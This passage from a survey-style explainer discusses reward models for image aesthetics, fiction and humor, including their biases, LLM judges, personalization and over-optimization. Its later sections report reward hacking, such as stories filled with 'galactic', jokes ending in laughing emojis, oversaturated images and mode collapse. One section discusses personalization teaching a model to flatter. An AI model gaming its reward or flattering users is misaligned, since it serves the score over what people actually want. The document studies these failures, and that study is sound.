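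Taylor and colleagues also examined the captions of the images that LAION had selected. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to score at least 6.5, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Selecting high-scoring images to train a generator would therefore change the mix of people in its training data as well as the mix of styles.

A low score for Picasso may accurately reflect popular taste, since many people might rather hang a Paris street scene than a Cubist portrait. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a general measure of artistic quality. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name for what it measures.

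### When the user asks for an ugly image

A reward model can also ignore what a particular user wants. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo and colleagues tested this with requests for deliberately unattractive images, which an artist might want for satire or to show the horror of war.

They started with 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They selected 12 aspects of image quality, such as lighting, color, clarity and emotion, from the guidelines for an existing set of human ratings. The guidelines describe what a bad result looks like for each aspect. For every caption, they picked two to four aspects at random and had an AI model rewrite the caption to ask for bad results on those aspects. A caption describing a dog on a beach might become a request for a blurred dog on a dim beach in clashing colors.

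Ten image generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the altered caption. A large AI model, Qwen3-VL, decided which of the two better matched the altered caption. To check these choices, 18 people judged a sample of 40 pairs, and the model's choices matched theirs 92 percent of the time, excluding ties. Guo and colleagues then gave each reward model the altered caption and both images to test whether it scored the matching image higher.

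| Model | Matching image scored higher | Separation (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.39 |

The image made from the altered caption usually matched that caption better, so a model could do well on the first measure by always choosing that image. The second measure corrects for this by showing how well a model's scores separate the pairs in which that image was the better match from those in which it wasn't.

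BLIP and CLIP are general networks for matching images with text, and neither was trained on people's preferences. ImageReward is built on a version of BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2.1 on versions of CLIP. The base networks usually picked the image that fitted the caption, so training on preferences seems to have made the reward models give less weight to the request. HPSv3's annotators were told not to judge by the text alone, while PickScore's users judged images they had requested themselves. This may help explain why PickScore did so much better than HPSv3, though the two models also differ in other ways.

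Guo and colleagues ran a simpler test of emotion. They generated happy images and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. When the caption called for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry image above the happy one only 19 percent of the time. The figure was 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness. BLIP's figures for the same three emotions were 96, 79 and 95 percent.

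Famous paintings also did badly. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, an early work of Fauvism, scored 1.73 on HPSv3 even though the caption named the style. High-scoring images typically get about 15. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks, using AI-written captions that described only what was visible. The artworks scored lower than AI-generated images, and some reward models ranked them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

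The reward models had learned mainly from AI-generated images, so they may have scored the paintings badly because paintings were unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues reply that a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid such styles whatever the cause. That is true if AI imitations of the paintings also score badly, and the results with unattractive images suggest they might.

Some generators showed the same bias. Flux Dev's image from the altered caption was the better match in 56 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for a version trained with DanceGRPO. Training another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on PickScore lowered the figure only slightly, from 71 to 69 percent. The choice of reward model may therefore matter a great deal, although the two generators and training methods also differed.

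### What if most users want the conventional image?

Someone who asks for a dog on a beach would presumably like an attractive picture, and a developer choosing a default can reasonably follow the majority. Requests for ugly images are probably rare, and an AI model, not users, wrote the ones in this experiment. Some people who make such a request may prefer the prettier image when they see it. MusicLM's users chose the clip that better matched their prompt only slightly more than half the time. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore, which was trained on users' choices, sometimes gave a more pleasing image a higher score than one that matched the prompt better.

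Guo and colleagues accept that a majority taste exists but argue that it shouldn't override an explicit request. They compare such an override to a sorting machine failing to fill an order for sour pineapples because most people like sweet ones.

Developers may be able to satisfy both groups, since a generator can evidently make conventionally attractive images by default and unattractive ones on request. Google's Nano Banana produced the better match for the altered caption in 99 percent of cases, and its images for the ordinary captions averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, about the same as Flux Dev's.

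It is still unclear whether people who ask for unattractive images really want them. Researchers could find users who make such requests on their own, show each a faithful image and a prettier one in random order, and ask which they would keep. If most kept the faithful image, reward models that favor the prettier one would be wrong about these users, however few there are. If most kept the prettier one, checking whether a reward model favors the faithful image would be a poor way to test it.

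Pick-a-Pic records real users' prompts and choices, and which user made them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these records to fit personal reward models for the 631 users with the most comparisons, and tested each model on 50 held-out choices. The same records might help researchers check whether people who ask for blurred or gloomy pictures also choose them.

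## Reward models of good writing and humor

A language model can judge prose by reading two stories, writing out the strengths and faults of each, and then picking one, whereas an image reward model returns only a number. Researchers disagree about whether writing the explanation first leads to better picks, and two of the main tests had opposite results.

### Three kinds of judge

A scoring model is an ordinary reward model, which reads one text at a time. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built theirs from small language models by adding a layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a story into a single score. They trained it on pairs of stories with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because a scoring model scores each story separately, it can rank hundreds of them with little compute.

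A reasoning judge reads two texts, writes an analysis and then gives a verdict on which is better. It can first learn by imitating analyses that led to the choice people made. These analyses often come from a stronger AI model, though *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques from people. The judge can then train by reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward whenever its verdict matches a recorded human choice. A program can compute this reward, but a match shows only that the judge agrees with whoever made the choice.

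A prompted LLM judge gets instructions but no training on people's choices. For example, *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) gives a model a description of a cartoon and two captions, and tells it to reason step by step and pick the caption that people found funnier. The wording of the prompt matters. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, tested them on 500 pairs of stories and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. One prompt listed qualities such as imagery and tension and had the model give its opinion, while another had it predict which story would get more votes on Reddit.

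### Two tests with different results

The stories in LitBench come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Votes depend on more than quality. Earlier stories have more time to collect them, so Fein and colleagues paired two stories only if the more popular one was posted later. The more popular story was also longer in 65 percent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length didn't predict which story was more popular. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

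After training, the best scoring model picked the more popular story 78 percent of the time, while the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73 percent of the time. A judge trained to read both stories and answer immediately also reached 78 percent, but training it to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72 percent.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. AI models wrote all the texts, which range from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (good enough to publish). A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the grades differed by at least one point, and the lengths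 were not too far apart.

With those clues gone, scoring models were right 52.7 percent of the time and prompted judges 53.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 81.8 percent for reasoning judges is one model's result in English. The three reasoning judges averaged about 65 percent across the two languages, and the weakest got about 54 percent.

Training explains much of the difference in results between the two tests. LitBench's scoring models were trained on more than 43,000 examples of the kind of preferences they had to predict, while WritingPreferenceBench used ready-made scoring models, including one designed for mathematics. The pairs in WritingPreferenceBench also seem harder, since prompted judges, which had no special training for either test, did worse on them too. This may be because polished AI texts resemble one another more than Reddit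 stories do, although the annotators saw clear differences, giving the preferred English texts an average score of 2.9 and the others 1.6.

Differences in training may also explain the disagreement about reasoning. LitBench's reasoning judge was trained on explanations by GPT-4.1, which matched Reddit voters' choices only 70 percent of the time. *UniCreative* (2026) later reached 80.7 percent on LitBench with a reasoning judge, slightly more than the scoring models, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge less accurate.

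WritingPreferenceBench has some flaws. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a judge that favors long texts could do well. Two unrelated scoring models have the same English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper also emphasizes how much accuracy varies between genres, citing a model that got 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so this model probably got 2 pairs right out of 11.

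LitBench's 78 percent doesn't fully hold for AI-written stories either. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their scoring model to pick the best and the worst. When 46 online workers compared the two, they chose the higher-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the lower-scoring one 41 percent. That margin is small for the best and worst of 64 stories, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

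### Judges in 2026

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight prompted judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The judges averaged 57.8 percent, ranging from about 51 percent for GPT-4o mini to 64 percent for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on. GPT-5.2, a generally stronger model, got only 53 percent without a rubric.

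Each judge saw every pair of texts twice, in opposite orders. In 62 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position both times, and so chose a different text when the order changed. It was right exactly once on each of these pairs, which contributed 31 points to its accuracy of 58.4 percent. The other 27.4 points came from the 38 percent of pairs on which it chose the same text both times. If it declared no ties, it was right on about 72 percent of those. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on only 11 percent of pairs but was right on just 57 percent of the rest. Discarding verdicts that change with the order would therefore make DeepSeek-V4-Flash's remaining verdicts much more accurate but hardly improve Kimi-K2.6's.

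More recent studies have looked at whether AI judges favor AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge preferred AI-written stories to human ones even though nothing in the text identified the author. Its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity. Using such a judge as a reward model could reinforce the mannerisms that training already gives AI prose.

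*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested one possible cause, that the training which makes models write predictably also makes them prefer predictable writing. It followed models through successive stages of training and found that this preference barely increased. However, when asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the original, untrained versions passed.

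*Aligning Autoresearch* tested judges on sections of academic papers. Judges that simply compared two versions of a section preferred the version by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to the human expert's version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases. When the judges used AI-written lists of criteria, they preferred the AI version every time. The researchers then adjusted the criteria on a set of expert-written sections until the experts' versions scored higher. The experts' versions also scored higher under the new criteria on papers outside that set. But the researchers assumed that the expert's version is always better, and the adjusted criteria may partly detect that a person wrote the text.

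### What New Yorker readers find funny

The best-studied data on humor comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions, and other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In 2023, the strongest models could tell a top-rated caption from a much lower-rated one only about 67 percent of the time.

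*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to errors in the written descriptions of the cartoons that the models worked from. Of the AI-generated descriptions, 23.5 percent contained mistakes, such as describing one of two snakes as a turtle. Correcting these raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70 to 73 percent in one test, and adding explanations of the jokes by o1-preview, a reasoning model, raised it to 76 percent. A humor expert judged that more than 85 percent of those explanations captured the joke, so the models could usually explain the jokes but still often picked the less popular caption.

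Telling GPT-4o to act as a lawyer, a literature student or the contest's founder raised its score by at most 3 points. Training it on readers' preferences helped much more. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. Five experts, including cartoonists and editors, judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
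|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after training | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority of five experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The trained model did about as well as the experts, although they judged too few pairs for small differences to mean much. Bob Mankoff, who founded the contest, was the best of the experts. On the closer pairs, even the experts' majority vote was wrong a third of the time. A developer who wants to improve a good joke needs a judge that can make distinctions at least as fine as those between the closer pairs.

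*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) argues that understanding a joke and matching an audience's taste are separate abilities, and that caption rankings test both at once. The results support this. More reasoning helped models understand jokes, but only data about the audience helped them much in matching its taste. A model trained on these rankings learns what readers of *The New Yorker* find funny, which may be of little use for a children's joke book.

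### A rubric for one joke

A rubric replaces the question "Is it funny?" with several narrower ones. A person or an LLM judge answers each, and the score is a weighted sum of the answers. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench used criteria for humorous writing such as whether a text breaks normal logic on purpose and gets its puns and ironic tone right.

Zhou and colleagues discuss a caption for a cartoon of people flying unaided. An onlooker says, "What is even crazier is that they mate for life." The made-up rubric below compares this caption with a dull alternative, "Look, those people can fly!"

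| Criterion | Weight | "Mate for life" | "Those people can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fits the picture | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The ending is unexpected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The speaker is oddly calm about something impossible | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| It has no words to spare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The rubric ranks the two captions correctly and shows why. But "What is even crazier is that they pay taxes" would also score 10, and most people would probably find it weaker. The original caption treats the flying humans as birds by borrowing what people say about swans, that they mate for life. We could add a criterion for borrowing a phrase from another subject, but Zhou and colleagues' other example, in which golfers looking at a flying saucer realize why the players ahead of them disappeared, works without a borrowed phrase. Writing criteria that work for new jokes is much harder than explaining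 a joke after hearing it.

### How much of taste fits into criteria

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including humor and fiction, along with real decisions about them such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They compared three ways of predicting those decisions. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third, the full model, also learned directly from the texts and decisions.

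They measured each method's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen popular text above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable taste that the criteria capture is

share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For votes on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore accounted for 0.165/0.292, or about 57 percent, of the full model's improvement over 0.5. For votes on jokes, the share was about 85 percent. This surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humor to be one of the hardest things to put into words. For experts' lists of the best stories, the criteria did as well as the full model.

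Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to search for better criteria that might close the gap with the full model. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that it would level off at about 0.668 however long the search continued. Better wording and stronger judges didn't close the gap either. The researchers also tried to remove clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting, because the full model could exploit them and make the gap look larger than it is.

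The high figure for jokes should be treated with some caution, because one of the two strongest criteria was whether a joke was likely to go viral, which is close to asking whether people will like it. A judge can answer that from what it has learned about popular jokes, even if nobody has put into words why people like them. The other criterion, whether the joke had a misdirection or reveal, does describe how jokes work. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as expressible depends on the judge.

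The missing part affects which stories a system selects. When the two methods picked different stories for the same prompt, the full model picked the readers' favorite about 1.5 times as often as the criteria did. The methods also disagreed about AI-written stories. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top pick was a half-dialogue scene between a master and an apprentice, while the full model's was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each method ranked the other's top pick about tenth of 22.

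Rubrics are therefore a reasonable way to find faults and to judge kinds of writing where a few known qualities matter most. For popular fiction, they leave out much of what can be predicted about readers' choices. Even a good rubric may not help a judge that applies it badly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rubrics improved only one of the eight judges on creative writing.

### Training a storyteller

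In January 2026, researchers at Alibaba used a reasoning judge to train a model to write stories. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, describe the process:

1. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in each of more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzed each pair in both orders. The researchers kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both of its verdicts matched the screenwriters', and trained the judge to imitate those analyses.
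3. The judge then practiced on the remaining pairs and on others where several AI models all agreed. It earned +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The training gave extra weight to confident mistakes and to correct answers the judge was unsure of.
4. The storyteller wrote several continuations of the same story. The researchers picked one at random as a reference, and the judge compared the others with it. Each continuation earned +1 if it won and −1 if it lost.

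The judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3 percent of 500 new pairs, compared with 54.1 percent for a scoring model of the same size, 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Even a judge that is wrong nearly a third of the time can improve a writer, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Consistent errors, however, push every story in the same direction.

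The researchers then had annotators compare stories for 300 new prompts. The trained storyteller won 72.4 percent of comparisons with its earlier version and lost 17.5 percent. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 59.1 percent and lost 25.4 percent. It also won 62.7 percent of comparisons with a storyteller trained the same way but with the scoring model as judge, so the better judge led to better stories.

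The comparison with Gemini is less informative, because the storyteller had trained on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels in the same format as the test, with a background, an outline and character profiles, and Gemini had not. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model now. And the annotators were rating stories as a task, not reading for pleasure.

### When readers disagree

Suppose half the readers of a strange, dark story rate it 9 out of 10, and the other half rate it 3. The mean is 6, the same as for a bland story that everyone rates 6. If readers instead choose between the two stories, half choose the dark one and half choose the bland one, so a Bradley-Terry model also learns to score them equally. If the developer knew which readers liked the dark story, it could give them that story and give everyone else the bland one, and the average rating would rise to 7.5.

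In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (August 2025), Jia, Song and colleagues looked for a common taste in 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from AI models. They chose creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 50 comparisons and found both answers acceptable in more than 92 percent of them, so voters had mostly been choosing which of two good answers they preferred.

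Jia and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to suggest why someone might prefer each answer, and used software to sort the reasons into two groups by meaning. If people shared one taste, the reasons for preferring winners might fall mainly into one group and the reasons for preferring losers into the other. The two groups matched winners and losers no better than chance, scoring 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some voters chose long, detailed answers, while others chose short, direct ones.

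Their conclusion that people have no unified preferences on such requests goes too far. Software that sorts the reasons into only two groups might divide them by subject, such as style and content, and miss a quality that winners have somewhat more often. The reasons were also GPT-4o's guesses, not the voters' own. Seven ordinary reward models predicted the winners 60 to 69 percent of the time, which they couldn't have done if voters had no taste in common.

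### A judge for each reader

A customizable reward model takes a written preference as an extra input. Jia and colleagues turned each comparison into two training examples, one with a reason to prefer answer A and one with a reason to prefer answer B. The model had to choose the answer that the reason favored. A model that ignored the reasons would get exactly half of the examples right.

The customizable model, with only 4 billion parameters, averaged about 95 percent accuracy on new topics and new kinds of criteria, compared with about 84 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also leaned toward the majority, which matters to readers with unusual tastes. When the stated preference pointed to the answer that the original voter had rejected, GPT-4.1's accuracy on new topics fell from 95.7 to 89.3 percent, while the customizable model's didn't fall. The stated preference also strongly affected how AIs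 ranked. Of 12 models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for people who wanted depth and last for those who wanted brevity, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse.

These percentages measure how well the model matches a description to the answer it describes, because GPT-4o wrote each preference after reading the same two answers. They don't measure how well the model predicts what a real person will enjoy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also suggests that matching answers to stated preferences is relatively easy. Given rubrics tailored to individual users, a prompted judge favored the same answer as human raters in 97.5 percent of 2,830 pairs. Finding out what belongs in a person's rubric is harder, especially if criteria miss over 40 percent of what is predictable about votes on stories.

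A personalized reward model learns from a person's choices instead, but one reader can't supply the 5,580 pairs that it took to learn the taste of *The New Yorker*'s audience. A practical solution is to start with a model of everyone's taste and learn only how this reader differs:

personal score = shared score + personal adjustment.

Suppose the shared model scores an action-packed story 0.5 points above a quiet one, but an adjustment based on a reader's past choices adds 0.8 points to quiet stories. The quiet story then scores 0.3 points higher for that reader. A few dozen choices might be enough to estimate a handful of such adjustments. Grouping people into types, as MeepleLM did with board-game players, needs even less data from each person but fits each person less closely.

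Personalization could also teach a model to flatter. Suppose a man who writes poetry asks an AI for criticism and always picks the kinder of two replies. His personal model will learn to reward praise, accurate or not. In a model trained on many people's judgments of the same replies, his choices would count for less, and the other judges would have no stake in his poems. A customizable model would at least require him to ask for gentle criticism, so he would know he was getting it. A developer could test for the problem by having him choose between criticisms of his own poems, and then between criticisms of a stranger's, without telling him why. If he prefers the kinder criticism only when the poems are his, the model should learn his taste from his answers about the stranger's.

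## What happens when a system is optimized against a learned taste

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a bad target for training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to write stories, with one of LitBench's scoring models as the reward. The score kept rising over 200 training steps, but by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The scoring model had learned from stories people posted on Reddit, and nobody had checked how it scored the kind of story that training produced.

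### Why accuracy isn't enough

Every reward model makes random errors, but these alone wouldn't make the outputs worse. Suppose a story's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Stories that score 2 then have a true quality of 1 on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring stories are still better on average.

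Quality can fall as the score rises only if the relationship between them changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons that a reward model learns from, it will learn to reward length. Training against the reward model then makes answers longer than any in those comparisons, until the extra length is only padding. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't include such long answers either.

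### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the smaller models while tracking how the large model scored those answers.

The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The divergence from the starting model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. The true quality gained follows the formula

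R = d(α − βd),

where α is the rate of improvement at the start and β is how quickly the reward model's errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5 and is back to its starting level at d = 10. The reward model's own score can keep rising all the way.

Those round numbers would be hard to reach by sampling, since d is only about 3.2 for the best of 60,000 answers. A worse reward model has a higher β. If β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, reached by taking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), and moved much farther from the starting model for the same improvement.

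Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons there was little improvement. These experiments are dated, and they used GPT-3 models on general requests. Gao and colleagues also point out that their set-up leaves out the error that arises when people's choices don't reflect what they really want.

Later work found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of human data. It grows roughly as

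√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed, or d². Once K exceeds about ln M, moving farther from the starting model brings no more real improvement. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by only about 22 percent. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, and their requests included code and mathematics, so the formula may not fit fun or humor as closely.

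### The same pattern in stories

Baldo and colleagues graded their storyteller on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a test in which an AI model judges the stories. When the scoring model provided the only reward, the storyteller's score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last training step. This is over-optimization, which researchers also call reward hacking.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better storyteller. They trained a large judge on Reddit votes, used its choices to train smaller judges, and then used the smaller judges to train storytellers. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But according to the large judge, the judges that answered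 immediately produced the better storyteller in seven of eight set-ups.

Training the same reasoning judge for even longer could make it less useful as a reward model. A version with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better story-writing model than a later version with 82.3 percent accuracy. Developers who choose a reward model only by its accuracy on a fixed test may therefore choose the wrong one.

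The comparison between the two types of judge is less certain. The large judge also answered immediately and came from the same family of models, so it may have favored storytellers trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare the storytellers' best versions, it preferred those trained by immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### Bright colors and merged limbs

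Reward hacking is easier to see in images. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues reported training Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with different rewards. HPS, which predicts people's preferences, led to vivid backgrounds and unnaturally saturated colors. Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check for the requested objects, led to simple scenes with those objects in the center, as did ORM, which checks whether an image matches its prompt. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier improvement, but the colors were still too strong.

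Whichever reward was used, the generator also made structural errors, or artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The rewards couldn't discourage these errors because they barely detected them. Hong and colleagues found this by collecting and scoring 202 pairs of images made from the same prompt, each with one clean image and one containing artifacts. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did so in 42 percent. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

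Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, a reward based on asking an image-reading model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". They used software and about 200 labeled images to improve the wording of the question, for example by adding an instruction to ignore deliberately surreal elements. ArtifactReward was higher for the clean image in 80 percent of the pairs, counting ties as half. They then added it to each of the other rewards and had GPT-4o grade the results.

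| Reward used in training | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.38 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, although it lowered the aesthetic grade when HPS was one of the rewards, probably because the colors became less intense. The table doesn't fit a simple account of reward hacking, because every reward made the images more realistic than the untrained generator's, even without ArtifactReward. But in a larger version of the generator, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. AI assigned all these grades, so they don't show whether people would prefer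 the more realistic, less vivid pictures.

### Phrases that impress at first

In AI fiction, the equivalent of a saturated color may be a flashy phrase. The blogger Nostalgebraist's essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" describes DeepSeek R1's habit of using such phrases in its stories. It borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a phrase that grabs attention at once. In May 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the essay and quoted examples from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. In one, a woman finds her shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". In another, a jar of laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floor like amber.

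Astral Codex Ten suggests that such phrases are easy to produce and sound literary for half a second, which is long enough to impress an untrained rater. They grate when they appear every three sentences. This explanation is plausible, but the blog assumes rather than shows that raters' choices shaped these two models.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in academic writing. It tested four reward models on the same sentences with and without their "rather than" clauses, and all four scored the sentences higher with them. Adding a clause of the same length without a contrast produced most of the gain, so the models were largely rewarding extra text. But the gain was largest for clauses that annoyed at least one reader. People comparing AI answers also tended to choose the ones containing "rather than", though those answers may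 have been better in other ways.

Padding can be worse in creative writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that a model trained with an ordinary scoring model added explanations and praise of its own work about seven times as long as those from a model trained with a reasoning judge. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says the familiar "not X but Y" construction probably comes from training on human preferences, but the evidence is indirect.

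Many readers may enjoy this style. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found an AI-written story more enjoyable than a human one in 67 percent of preference ratings. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that ordinary readers and literary critics value different features of a story, so a style that critics dislike may be what other readers want. But choosing between two stories doesn't show whether someone would still enjoy the style after twenty, so a reward model trained on single comparisons learns only about first reactions.

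### A joke writer discovers the laughing emoji

Models trained to be funny can take the same shortcuts. In one hobby project, a developer trained Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, to write jokes. The model first learned from 48,000 examples of internet humor. A smaller model then scored its jokes on seven criteria, such as whether they named specific people and stuck to one premise. After a few hundred steps, Kimi K2 was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji, because jokes with emojis scored higher. The developer added an eighth criterion, which gave a score of zero to any joke with hedging, comments about itself or a laugh signal such as an emoji.

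Two attempts to collect comparisons automatically had failed. The developer first tried to learn from likes on TikTok comments, but the top comments included rows of laughing emojis with 50,000 likes. In the second attempt, GPT-4o mini wrote "funny" and "unfunny" versions of the same material. The "funny" versions were mostly longer and more frantic, and the "unfunny" ones were often closer to real deadpan humor.

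The developer published 20 of the finished model's jokes, and some are quite good. But there were no audience ratings and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the criteria made it funnier. Its style may have come mainly from the examples. The emoji rule worked because the trick was obvious. A judge's bias toward a certain kind of absurdity would be much harder to notice. anruigu (2026) imagines a meme generator and an AI judge learning from each other until both settle on random nonsense that nobody finds funny, and suggests regularly retraining the judge on new human ratings.

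### When every story starts the same way

Outputs can also become more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. In one of Raychev and colleagues' set-ups, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of the storyteller had the same opening line. Someone comparing two of these stories would see nothing wrong with the score, since both start that way, and would notice the problem only after reading many of them.

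Researchers measure variety at several levels. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) counted words on a test of divergent thinking and found that each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output. "Galaxy" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families tested. Other studies convert whole answers into lists of numbers and calculate how similar they are, or group answers by meaning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which 40 to 79 percent of questions produced answers with only one meaning after training on preferences. But those were factual questions, where giving the same answer every time may be correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a model's outputs are as similar to one another as the texts they are supposed to resemble are.

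One cause of lost variety is the mathematics of reward training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, restate a standard result about the policy that best balances reward against divergence. It takes the original probability of each output, multiplies it by

exp(r / w),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and w is the weight of the penalty for divergence. Suppose a story has two possible endings that are equally likely at first, and 62 percent of readers prefer the happy one. A Bradley-Terry model gives the happy ending a lead of 0.5. If w is 1, the trained policy writes the happy ending 62 percent of the time, which matches the readers. If w is 0.1, it does so more than 99 percent of the time. The reward model is perfectly accurate in both cases, but the second policy almost never writes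 the ending that 38 percent of readers prefer.

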